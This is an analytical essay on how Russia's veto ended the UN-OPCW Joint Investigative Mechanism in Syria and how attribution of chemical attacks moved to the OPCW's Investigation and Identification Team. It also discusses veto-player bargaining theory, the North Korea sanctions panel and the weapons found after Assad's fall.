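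Wu justified that vote by citing the need for unity and called for "patient consultations". The mandate had less than six hours left, so further consultations meant letting it lapse. Insisting on unity also left the decision to the most determined objector, in this case Russia. China's vote could not have saved the Mechanism, but a yes would have left Russia as the only permanent member unwilling to grant another month, and China chose not to isolate it.

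## Why could one vote end a body that all fifteen members had created?

Russia could end the Mechanism alone because it had an end date. The UN Security Council had created it for one year "with a possibility of future extension", and each extension was a new decision that a permanent member could veto. Russia could keep voting against extensions until the mandate expired, without having to propose closing the Mechanism or find another member who wanted to close it.

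After the last vote, Uruguay's representative called it "paradoxical" that the Council had ended a body it had set up itself, according to the UN Security Council's meeting record. Twelve members had just voted to keep the Mechanism. It closed because their proposal failed, so strictly speaking the Council had made no decision.

The Mechanism would close unless the Council passed a resolution to extend it, so one veto could end it. If resolution 2235 had contained no end date, the Mechanism would have continued by default. Russia would then have needed a new resolution to close it, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed.

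### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the political science term "veto player" for any person or group that must agree before the status quo can change. The president, the House and the Senate are veto players for American laws. Each permanent member of the Security Council is a veto player there, although it can let a draft through by abstaining.

In *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis defines the "winset" of the status quo as the outcomes that could replace it. An outcome belongs to the winset only if enough players, including every veto player, prefer it to the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their aims, the smaller the winset tends to be and the less can change.

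A veto protects the default, which is the outcome if no proposal passes. Tsebelis notes in a footnote that "winset of the default outcome" would be a more exact term than "winset of the status quo". In most legislatures the default and the status quo are the same, because the old law stays in force when a bill fails. They differ when a mandate is about to expire. On the evening of 17 November 2017, the Mechanism was still working, but it would end unless the Council renewed its mandate. The five vetoes therefore did not protect it, and Russia's veto brought about a change that most members opposed.

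Tsebelis also explains that whoever writes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal can usually pick the outcome it likes best from those the others would accept, but that it makes no difference who writes it if they would accept nothing. That fits the end of the Mechanism, when the United States, Japan and Bolivia (using Russia's text) all sponsored drafts to extend the mandate and every draft failed.

### Who can demand the most?

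*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how the default affects bargaining. An official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget possible and puts a single figure to a vote. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level fixed by law. Each voter has an ideal budget and prefers budgets closer to it.

Suppose the deciding voter's ideal school budget is $10 million, and the voter dislikes spending too little and too much equally. If the fall-back, the budget that applies when the official's proposal is rejected, is $8 million, the voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If the fall-back is zero, the voter will accept up to $20 million, because twice the ideal budget is no worse than no money at all. The official can therefore get a larger budget when the fall-back is worse for the voter.

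Oregon's school districts were in a similar situation. They could raise a limited amount without asking voters. The limit was based on what the district had spent in 1916 and grew by 6 per cent a year, but in many districts it was tiny or zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that those districts would spend more than similar districts that could raise more without a vote.

Oregon later changed the fall-back. From 1987 to 1990, a school district whose voters rejected its proposed budget could still spend at least as much as it had the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. This is good evidence that changing the fall-back can shift bargaining power, at least over school budgets.

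In Oregon the threat worked because voters feared the fall-back. On the Council, the United States wrote most of the proposals, but it could not threaten Russia with the Mechanism's closure because Russia was willing to accept it. The members who wanted the Mechanism had more to fear from closure, so Russia only had to offer them something slightly better than closure. To win Russia's agreement, they had to offer terms it preferred to having no Mechanism.

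The following invented scores show how much this matters. One permanent member supports the Mechanism and another opposes it, and both have a veto.

| Outcome | Value to the supporter | Value to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism on its existing terms | 10 | −5 |
| Mechanism under tight restrictions | 3 | 1 |
| No Mechanism | 0 | 0 |

If the default is closure, the opponent vetoes a renewal on existing terms, because renewal is worth −5 to it and closure is worth 0. Both members prefer the restricted version to closure, so the best the supporter can get is that version, which is worth 3 to it. If the default is continuation on existing terms, the supporter can refuse every change and keep its 10, so the opponent must offer something else in return for restrictions. The members' preferences and vetoes are the same in both cases.

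In November 2017 the supporters rejected the restricted version, with seven members voting against Russia's text. This suggests that they thought a Mechanism on those terms was worse than none, or that they still hoped for a better offer. If they thought it was worse than none, the supporter's 3 in the table becomes −1, and no outcome remains that both members prefer to closure. Russia got more from this kind of bargaining over cross-border aid, where supporters accepted smaller and smaller renewals.

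Romer and Rosenthal's model covers a single vote, in which the official knows exactly what voters want. Council members meet repeatedly, however, and a veto can damage a government's reputation. That risk may explain why Russia took such trouble over the order of voting on 16 November and why it denied having closed the Mechanism. The risk also gave Russia some reason to compromise, though evidently not enough.

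### The 2017 votes under five rules

The votes on the three draft resolutions that Russia vetoed can be recounted under other voting rules. In the last two rows of the table, a vote against renewal counts as a vote to close the Mechanism. This overstates support for closing it, since Russia and Bolivia both said they wanted it to continue in some form.

| Rule | 24 October and 16 November (11–2–2) | 17 November (12–2–1) | Result |
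|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes in favour and no permanent member against (the Charter rule) | 11 in favour, Russia against | 12 in favour, Russia against | Mechanism ends |
| Nine votes in favour, with no veto | 11 in favour | 12 in favour | Mechanism continues |
| Two thirds of those voting yes or no | 11 of 13 (85%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | Mechanism continues |
| Continues unless nine members vote to close it | 2 to close | 2 to close | Mechanism continues |
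| Continues unless all five permanent members agree to close it | 1 of 5 agrees | 1 of 5 agrees | Mechanism continues |

The Mechanism ends only under the Charter rule. Under the second and third rules, the Council would have extended it for another year on 24 October, and the November votes would have been unnecessary.

The table assumes that members would have voted the same way under every rule, but China, for example, might have voted no if its vote had mattered. Small changes like this would not alter the results. If every member that abstained in October had voted no, the draft would still have had 11 of 15 votes, or 73 per cent. To change the result, three supporters would have had to withdraw their support under the plain nine-vote rule, and seven more members would have had to vote for closure under the fourth rule.

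A different voting rule could have affected what states did before the vote more than the vote itself. Without a veto to avoid, the United States would have had less reason to revise its draft three times. Russia might also have refused to create the Mechanism in 2015 if it had known it could not end the body later.

The Council could not choose the second or third rule, because Article 27 of the Charter fixes how it votes. It could have come close to the fifth rule by leaving the end date out of resolution 2235.

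### The case for end dates

There are good reasons to give a body an end date. It may take on tasks nobody gave it, keep spending after its work is done, or come under the influence of the governments that fund it. An end date forces members to review the body and lets them stop it without agreeing on its faults. Under the fifth rule, the United States could have kept the Mechanism running even if the other fourteen members had lost confidence in it.

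An end date can also make a body easier to create, because a government that is unsure about an investigation risks less by agreeing to one year than to an indefinite term. The limit may have helped win Russia's vote in 2015, since Russia knew it would soon vote on the Mechanism again. If the only realistic alternative was no Mechanism at all, the end date was worth accepting to get the six attributions the Mechanism made.

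But an end date does not always work as its supporters intend. In 1976 members of the US Congress proposed that federal programmes should expire unless Congress reauthorized them at least every five years, to eliminate outdated ones. Romer and Rosenthal thought such a law could have the opposite effect. If legislators were unwilling to let an important programme's budget fall to zero, the agency that wrote the proposal could get more money because rejecting it would leave the programme with nothing. They suggested that a fall-back budget above zero would control spending better. The end date in their example helped the agency because legislators feared closure, whereas on the Council it helped Russia, which did not fear the mechanism's closure.

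Short mandates can disrupt an investigation when renewal comes late, as it did in 2016. They also give investigators a reason to soften or delay a finding, because they have to ask for more time from governments they may be about to blame. The Mechanism did not give in to that pressure over Khan Shaykhun, but a more cautious team might have.

The risk also adds up over time. If each yearly renewal had a 90 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, a body would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals.

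Council members could keep most of the benefits of an end date by reviewing an investigative body's costs and methods every year and letting the body continue unless the Council decided to change or close it. This would have protected the Mechanism much better in 2017. It would also have given Russia less control, so Russia might not have voted for the Mechanism in 2015.

### The North Korea panel

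In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of another monitoring body, the Panel of Experts on North Korea. The Panel investigated breaches of the UN sanctions on the country's nuclear and missile programmes and reported twice a year. The US representative said that the Council's votes to renew its mandate had been unanimous for 14 years. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records that on 28 March a draft to extend the mandate until 30 April 2025 received 13 votes in favour, with Russia against and China abstaining. The mandate expired a month later. The draft would have passed under either of the alternative renewal rules in the table above.

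Russia's vote could end only the monitoring of the sanctions, because the sanctions had no end date. Associated Press (2024) reported that they remained in force.

According to South Korea's representative, Russia wanted a one-year end date for all the sanctions as part of the deal to renew the Panel. If the other members had agreed, Russia could have ended the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal. South Korea's representative called the conditions "completely unacceptable". Malta's representative said the draft already contained significant compromises, including a link between the renewal and wider discussions about the sanctions.

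Russia argued that the sanctions had lost their relevance and that the Panel published biased information based on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. China's representative said that sanctions should not be "set in stone or be indefinite". That complaint has some merit, because when a measure has no end date, one permanent member can keep it in force long after the others have changed their minds. This was a reason to review the sanctions, but it did not require the Council to stop checking whether states were obeying them.

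The US representative gave a simpler explanation, that the Panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations during the previous year. By then North Korea was supplying ballistic missiles and other weapons for Russia's war in Ukraine, although UN sanctions prohibited North Korea from exporting arms, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. This explains the timing better than Russia's criticism of the Panel's methods, since Russia had voted for every earlier renewal. The Panel was now examining Russia itself, whereas the investigators in Syria had blamed Russia's ally.

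The Council committee that oversees the sanctions survived because it did not depend on the Panel's mandate. But according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the committee still had no chair that summer because Council members could not agree on who should lead their committees.

### Monitoring outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven countries set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team does not need a Council mandate, so Russia cannot veto its renewal.

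The team that replaced the Panel published its first report, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, on 29 May 2025, thirteen months after the Panel's mandate expired. It has reported less often than the Panel did, with a second report, on cyber activity, in October 2025 and a third, on North Korean workers abroad, in September 2026.

The team depends on its members' own information and on open sources. In MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team acknowledged that it could not independently verify everything it took from the media, but expressed high confidence in its findings. Before publication, it notified 35 countries and gave them a chance to respond, so countries outside the team could challenge or correct its work. It included replies that contained substantial new information or described action against the use of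 North Korean workers.

North Korea dismissed the team as a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*). A government under sanctions would probably reject any monitor, so its dismissal is weak evidence about the quality of the team's work. A more serious problem is that some Security Council members seem to think the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate. Security Council Report suggested that the team could gain credibility by admitting more countries and explaining more about how it operates.

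Its findings still have some practical use. In late October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union cited them in a joint statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activity and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). But those governments already supported the sanctions. Neither China nor Russia belongs to the team, although its latest report has long chapters on North Korean workers in both countries.

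## What replaced the Mechanism?

For seven months after the Mechanism's mandate expired, no international body had the specific task of naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Fact-Finding Mission continued its work. The UN Commission of Inquiry could still blame a party, as it had for the Khan Shaykhun attack, but it also covered many other wartime abuses.

Investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for two attacks in those months. On 4 February 2018 a helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on Saraqib, in Idlib province. On 7 April a helicopter dropped two more on Douma, a city near Damascus that government forces were fighting to retake. Gas from one of them killed 43 people in an apartment building.

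On 10 April the Security Council voted on three drafts. The American draft would have created a new body for one year to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. It received twelve votes, but Russia vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against, and China abstained. A rival Russian draft would also have set up investigators, but it left the Council to decide who was responsible, so Russia could have blocked any finding against Syria. It failed with six votes in favour. A second Russian draft, supporting a visit to Douma by the Fact-Finding Mission, failed with five.

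Four days later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. The Fact-Finding Mission did not start collecting samples in Douma until 21 April, so the three governments acted on their own conclusions about who was guilty. A working Mechanism would probably not have changed that, since it had taken more than six months to report on Khan Shaykhun. But it could have checked their conclusions afterwards, a task that nobody was assigned in April 2018.

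### Did the closure encourage attacks?

The numbers are too small and too uneven to show that the Mechanism's closure led to the attacks in Saraqib and Douma, although both came within five months of it.

Investigators have blamed Syrian forces for five attacks during the Mechanism's 27 months, or about one every five and a half months. The rate after it closed depends on the end date used. There were two such attacks in the seven months between the closure and states' agreement on a replacement, or one every three and a half months. There were no more before the replacement started work, 19 months after the closure, so the rate over that longer period was about one every nine months.

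These are also only the attacks that investigators chose to pursue and could attribute. By mid-2019 the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 39 incidents since April 2014, according to a progress report by the OPCW (2019). Even that larger count includes only cases the Mission had finished.

Another possible explanation for the timing is military. Syrian forces attacked Douma during an offensive to recapture it, and they would have had the same reasons to do so if the Mechanism had still existed.

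The Mechanism's existence did not prevent chemical attacks. Four of the five during its lifetime came within twelve days in March and April 2017, starting less than a month after Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on its findings. Syrian commanders may have cared more about the lack of a penalty than the presence of investigators, although this is an inference from timing.

### The June 2018 decision

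Britain and its allies then turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto, to identify who had used chemical weapons. The British government blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in the English city of Salisbury on 4 March 2018, so it had its own reason to want a stronger OPCW.

Eleven countries asked for a special session of the Conference of the States Parties. The request needed the support of a third of the members, and more than 64 countries approved it (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The session opened in The Hague on 26 June.

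Russia and its partners tried to change the British draft before the vote. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment, but none received more than 23 votes. Russia and China withdrew their own draft in favour of Burundi's, which Burundi withdrew after the British text passed.

The British draft needed a two-thirds majority, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018), and won by 82 votes to 24. McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of the year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that another 26 states abstained. The Conference counts only votes for and against, so the draft had 77 per cent. If abstentions had counted, it would have had 62 per cent and failed.

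Some of the states that voted no were not close allies of Syria. The roll call in the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists India, South Africa, the Philippines, Botswana, Namibia and Uganda among the opponents. Kazakhstan also voted no, although it had voted to renew the Mechanism the previous November. A state could therefore support an attribution body under the Security Council and still object to one inside the OPCW.

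The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) directed the Technical Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria, past or future, and set no end date. Outside Syria, the Director-General could help identify attackers only if a state investigating an attack on its own territory asked for help.

### Was it legal?

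Russia argued that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states, and that attribution was an important part of that power. Iran argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat the right to assign responsibility. The opponents argued that members would have to amend the treaty before either could do so.

Russia's version is the weaker of the two, because naming an attacker does not compel anyone to act, and the new investigators could not make a final finding that a state had broken the treaty.

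Iran's argument is stronger. The OPCW (2020) team set out the legal basis for its work in its first report on Syria. The Convention lets the Conference decide any matter related to the treaty, and the Secretariat must carry out the functions the Conference delegates to it. The treaty's verification rules also require inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report "any information that might serve to identify the origin" of the weapons.

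The origin of a weapon does not establish who used it, as the Mechanism had acknowledged when it traced the Khan Shaykhun sarin to Syria's stockpile. The rule on origins would therefore not have been enough by itself. But the Conference's general power to decide and delegate covers identifying the user, and nothing in the treaty reserves attribution for another body, so the supporters' reading is the better one, though no court has ruled on it.

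A protest letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated accused Western countries of violating the Convention's "consensus principle". But no member can use that principle as a veto, because the Convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority.

### The fight over money

States that had lost the June vote could still try to deny the new team its funding. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council voted on a 2019 budget that included money for attribution. McLeish gives the result as 27 in favour, five against and eight abstaining. Approval requires two thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no, and the budget failed by one vote.

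The budget went to the full Conference in November, where abstentions do not count. After defeating three amendments from Iran and Russia, members passed it by 99 votes to 27, with 18 abstentions. China and Russia also proposed a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision, but lost by 82 votes to 30.

With 126 states voting yes or no, opponents would have needed 43 votes to stop the budget. That is much harder than using one permanent member's veto, but the team's funding still has to pass again in each new budget. CBW Events, a group that follows these meetings, noted that the OPCW was moving to two-year budgets in 2019. Opponents would therefore have fewer chances to block the money. To abolish the team itself, they would need a two-thirds majority of their own.

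Russia may have been ready to do more than vote. On 13 April 2018, the day before the missile strikes, Dutch intelligence stopped Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks from near its headquarters. McLeish quotes the Dutch defence minister's account of the operation.

### The Investigation and Identification Team

The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) began work in June 2019, a year after the decision and 19 months after the Mechanism closed. Arab News' *New chemical weapons team to launch first Syria investigations* reported that the team had ten members, fewer than half the Mechanism's core staff.

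By January 2026 the team had issued five reports covering seven attacks. It blamed Syrian government forces for six of them and Islamic State for one.

| Report | Attack | Party blamed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 (sarin twice, chlorine once) | Syrian air force | Bomb fragments, composition of the sarin, flight data |
| Second, April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | Chlorine cylinder, damaged valve, helicopter activity |
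| Third, January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | Samples, drop tests, simulated trajectories, witnesses |
| Fourth, February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 (sulfur mustard) | Islamic State | Artillery fire from ground held by Islamic State |
| Fifth, January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 (chlorine) | Syrian air force | Examination of the cylinder, simulated trajectories, witnesses |

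The IIT replaced the Mechanism's three levels of evidence with a single standard, "reasonable grounds". It reaches a finding when reliable information would lead an ordinarily prudent person to believe that someone was involved. The team compared this to the standard at which the International Criminal Court can issue an arrest warrant. This standard is enough to justify a prosecution but well below what a court needs to convict, so treating the reports as verdicts overstates them.

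The team also considered whether opposition groups had staged the attacks. One theory was that they had collected pieces of sarin bombs from a Syrian testing range and planted them at Ltamenah. The IIT found this implausible because the chemical munitions tested at the range had held sulfur mustard, as al-bab's *New OPCW report blames Assad regime for three chemical attacks in Syria* explains. Investigators repeatedly asked the Syrian government for evidence of staging and received none.

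### Kafr Zeita

The fifth report covers an attack near Kafr Zeita, the town in Hama province where the Mechanism had left two earlier cases undecided. Syria cooperated with an IIT investigation for the first time, after President Bashar al-Assad fled the country in December 2024. The report's reasoning is easier to check than much of the Mechanism's work because the OPCW (2026) published many of the measurements.

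On the evening of 1 October 2016 a yellow gas cylinder hit a hillside about 300 metres from an underground hospital. The gas injured at least 35 people and killed nobody. First responders photographed the cylinder the next morning, and the Fact-Finding Mission obtained it in April 2017. It stayed in OPCW custody, so the IIT could measure and test the cylinder itself.

Investigators first examined whether the cylinder had held chlorine. Its markings showed that it came from a Chinese factory in 2001 and could hold 160 kilograms of the gas. Rust from the neck contained seven times as much chloride as rust from the body, which was consistent with chlorine streaming out of the top. A compound that forms when chlorine reacts with the cylinder's paint was 21 times more concentrated near the neck.

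The broken brass valve helped date the release. Chlorine gas strips zinc from brass and leaves a red-brown surface, which corrosion later covers. The valve was still red-brown in photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack. This counted against the idea that somebody had brought in a cylinder from an old attack.

A ballistics expert then estimated how fast the cylinder had been travelling. In simulations, the bulge in its head required an impact at about 120 metres a second, within 20 degrees of a right angle to the ground. Another expert ran more than 40,000 simulated drops and found three possibilities:

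- a helicopter flying at 10 metres a second, more than 800 metres up;
- a helicopter flying at 70 metres a second, more than 550 metres up;
- an aeroplane flying at 110 metres a second, no more than 150 metres up.

These figures pass a simple check. Without air resistance, objects dropped from those minimum helicopter heights would hit the ground at about 125 metres a second, and one dropped from the aeroplane at a height of 150 metres would hit it at about 123 metres a second. Air resistance would slow each slightly.

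The investigators ruled out the aeroplane because it would have had to follow a path that no witness described, and 20 witnesses reported seeing or hearing a helicopter. They ruled out a drop by hand because no nearby building or cliff was high enough.

To find out where the helicopter came from, the team looked at 13 airbases within range. It ruled out six held by opposition forces, and Aleppo's airport, which was too close to the front line and too far from the target. Satellite images showed suitable helicopters at only four of the remaining six, and witnesses, including at least five people who had been watching for aircraft that evening, pointed to Hama.

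The evidence was weaker here. The Mechanism had wanted flight records for years, and in September 2025 Syria's new government handed over those for the Hama base on the day of the attack. They listed no suitable helicopter taking off at the right time. This did not settle the matter, because experts told the IIT that Syrian forces might have left a secret chemical mission out of the records. That is plausible, but it means that the missing entry did not count against the finding, even though a matching one would have supported it.

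Russian forces also flew the same type of helicopter in Syria. The IIT attributed this flight to Syria because witnesses traced it to Hama, where Syrian helicopters of that type were based, and because the team found no evidence of another operator. The evidence for a helicopter drop is therefore stronger than the evidence for who flew the helicopter, although both point to the Syrian air force.

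The team never reached Kafr Zeita, although the new government had given permission. It cited security and logistical problems, and its experts thought little evidence would remain after so much time and later damage. It also could not establish who ordered this attack.

### The dispute over Douma

The most serious criticism of the OPCW's work came from two of its own former inspectors and concerned the Fact-Finding Mission's investigation of Douma.

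In July 2018 the Mission reported possible evidence of chlorine and no evidence of sarin in Douma (al-bab, *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence of sarin, in Douma*, 2018). In its final report, in March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. It described the two cylinders only as a "possible" source.

Two months later an internal assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked. He thought the cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the investigation, complained that managers had left important doubts out of the Mission's first published report, including doubts about whether the victims' symptoms fitted chlorine. Russia and Syria, which already claimed that rebels and the White Helmets had staged the attack, took up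 both men's arguments.

The OPCW replied in February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, said that Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and that Whelan had left the organisation before most of the analysis took place. He said they could not accept that the evidence did not support their views.

If the two men lacked much of the evidence, that was a good reason to doubt their conclusions, but it did not refute Henderson's engineering argument. His position on the team had no bearing on whether that argument was correct.

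The IIT's later work answered it better. For its report (OPCW, 2023), the team hired trajectory and impact experts who had not worked on the case, commissioned drop tests from two outside institutions and simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. It also compared two independently developed models of how the gas had spread. It concluded that one cylinder had hit a roof without fully breaking through, then released chlorine at very high concentrations into the building below. The other had fallen through a roof into an empty apartment and leaked slowly.

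These results support a drop from a helicopter, and anyone who thinks the cylinders were placed by hand also has to explain how 43 people died in one building. But the OPCW again ran the tests itself, and outsiders can no longer repeat the measurements because the cylinders are gone. Their loss does more to keep the dispute open than anything the two inspectors did. Syria told the OPCW in May 2018 that it was keeping the cylinders in a secure place for its own investigation. In July 2021 it said they no longer existed, and it never shared any results.

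### What the team could not do

The IIT could not force anyone to give it evidence or access. Syria had to cooperate under the Convention and resolution 2118, but it refused to issue visas to the team, and the IIT did not enter the country until February 2025. States that moved attribution to the OPCW gained a body that Russia could not close alone, but they lost the limited access to Damascus and Shayrat that the Mechanism had received.

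Russia also invoked its legal objection after the OPCW asked it in January 2022 for information about Douma. It replied that the June 2018 decision had exceeded the Conference's powers and that the treaty's duty to cooperate therefore did not apply to the team's work.

The team also could not reopen the Mechanism's findings. The June decision covers cases on which the Mechanism "has not issued a report". The Secretariat's description in a note (OPCW, 2019) is slightly broader and covers cases in which the Mechanism reached no conclusion about responsibility. On that reading, the IIT could take up the five cases the Mechanism left undecided, but not the six it decided.

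Not reopening the Mechanism's cases avoided competing official findings. It also left the hospital records from Khan Shaykhun unchecked and the bomb calculation missing, although a second investigation might have strengthened or corrected the finding on that attack.

### From findings to consequences

The June decision requires the OPCW to share its evidence with the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), which collects and analyses evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares files for prosecutors. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, created the IIIM in December 2016.

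The International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) could not replace the Joint Investigative Mechanism, because it prepares evidence for courts and does not publish findings on which side carried out an attack. It also has no court of its own, so its files lead to a trial only if a prosecutor with jurisdiction uses them. Its advantage is that it can keep evidence until a suspect comes within a court's reach.

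The OPCW's members could also penalise Syria themselves. In July 2020, after the IIT's first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did not comply. In April 2021, nine days after the IIT's second report, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. It did not restore them until 2026.

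Arms Control Today's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to censure Syria, with 34 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, but at the OPCW that was not enough to protect Syria. The number of opponents had fallen from 24 in June 2018. Some of that drop may reflect the two reports, although more states also abstained.

The suspension was a mild penalty because Syria's single vote had rarely mattered, and it did not make Assad's government cooperate. Less than three months later, the government announced the loss of the Douma cylinders, and it did not answer the IIT's requests for information in December 2021 and June 2024. Russia could still veto any Security Council sanctions. Arias presented the Douma findings to the Council in February 2023, according to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind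 deadly chlorine gas attack*, but the Council imposed none.

### How long attribution took

The clearest drawback of replacing the Mechanism was delay. The table shows how many full months passed between each attack and the report that named those responsible.

| Attack | Attributed by | Date of report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes, 21 April 2014 | Mechanism | 24 August 2016 | 2 years 4 months |
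| Sarmin, 16 March 2015 | Mechanism | 24 August 2016 | 1 year 5 months |
| Qmenas, 16 March 2015 | Mechanism | 21 October 2016 | 1 year 7 months |
| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Mechanism | 24 August 2016 | 1 year |
| Umm Hawsh, 15–16 September 2016 | Mechanism | 26 October 2017 | 1 year 1 month |
| Khan Shaykhun, 4 April 2017 | Mechanism | 26 October 2017 | 6 months |
| Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | IIT | 8 April 2020 | 3 years |
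| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | IIT | 12 April 2021 | 3 years 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | IIT | 27 January 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Marea, 1 September 2015 | IIT | 22 February 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | IIT | 21 January 2026 | 9 years 3 months |

The median delay was about 15 months for the Mechanism's six attacks and just over three years for the IIT's seven. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the IIT because the two slowest cases were already old when it was created.

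The veto accounts for much of the 36-month delay over Ltamenah. For 19 of those months, no attribution team was at work. Without the veto, the Mechanism might have taken up the case in late 2017.

It accounts for much less of the delay over Kafr Zeita. The Fact-Finding Mission did not confirm that attack until January 2022, more than five years after it happened and almost five years after the Mission received the cylinder. The IIT opened its investigation two years after that and took another 22 months to report. Like the Mechanism, the IIT had to wait for the Mission, so moving the work to The Hague did not shorten the first and longest of those delays.

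## What has been found in Syria since Assad fell?

Since Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, OPCW inspectors have found bombs, rockets and chemicals that his government never declared. The finds show that Syria did not disarm completely after 2013. They also make some earlier attributions more credible, though they do not by themselves prove who carried out any particular attack.

### A declaration nobody could confirm

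The OPCW had certified the destruction of only what Syria declared. Al-Bab (2025) noted that people on social media took this to mean Syria had no chemical weapons left. From 2014 a team of OPCW specialists questioned Syrian officials about gaps in the declaration. Two years later Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, complained that many of the answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible".

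The OPCW raised 26 issues with Syria's chemical weapons declaration. Seven had been resolved and 19 were still open on 24 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The open issues involved possibly large quantities of undeclared chemical warfare agents and munitions.

After the change of government, inspectors had much more to check than the 26 locations Syria had declared. The OPCW had information that more than 100 others might have been involved in chemical weapons work. Inspectors began visiting in March 2025, and by May 2026 they had been to more than 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed former experts from the weapons programme. At that pace, visiting the remaining hundred or so would take about six more years.

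### Barrels and missing cylinders

In August 2025 the inspectors took samples from decaying buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. The team returned in January 2026 for four more samples, and these contained a second agent. The OPCW did not name the agents in its May report or estimate how much the barrels had held, so the find is evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but not that the country had a large hidden arsenal.

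Some material disappeared under the new government. Syria told the OPCW that 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a location near Aleppo, which inspectors visited in late January. The army opened an investigation, and in May the OPCW was still waiting for the final results.

Threats to several places in Syria then forced the inspectors to leave on 17 March 2026. They were back by the beginning of May.

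### The weapons found in May 2026

That month, a team visited several undeclared locations near the northern coast and in central Syria. It found dozens of bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) reports more than 70 munitions and lists ingredients for sarin among the chemicals.

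Some of the bombs were the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA (Hammoud, *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, 2026). Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, said the discovery confirmed that the former government had "withheld information" and tried to mislead the organization (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026).

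In June Syria added the finds to its declaration. It listed another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty chemical munitions, and two storage facilities, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, where it was keeping the newly found material. Even empty, such munitions count as chemical weapons under the treaty.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council on 3 September that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. This was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions. According to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), the US representative said the weapons awaiting destruction were empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta respectively.

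Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias that summer, gave the same figure of 42 bombs to the OPCW's members on 24 November. She added that inspectors had identified more suspected chemical weapons equipment earlier that month (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). On 23 November, the Syrian minister Raed al-Saleh had announced the destruction of a first chemical "missile" and shown delegates a piece of it, according to Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*. He may have meant one of the 42 bombs.

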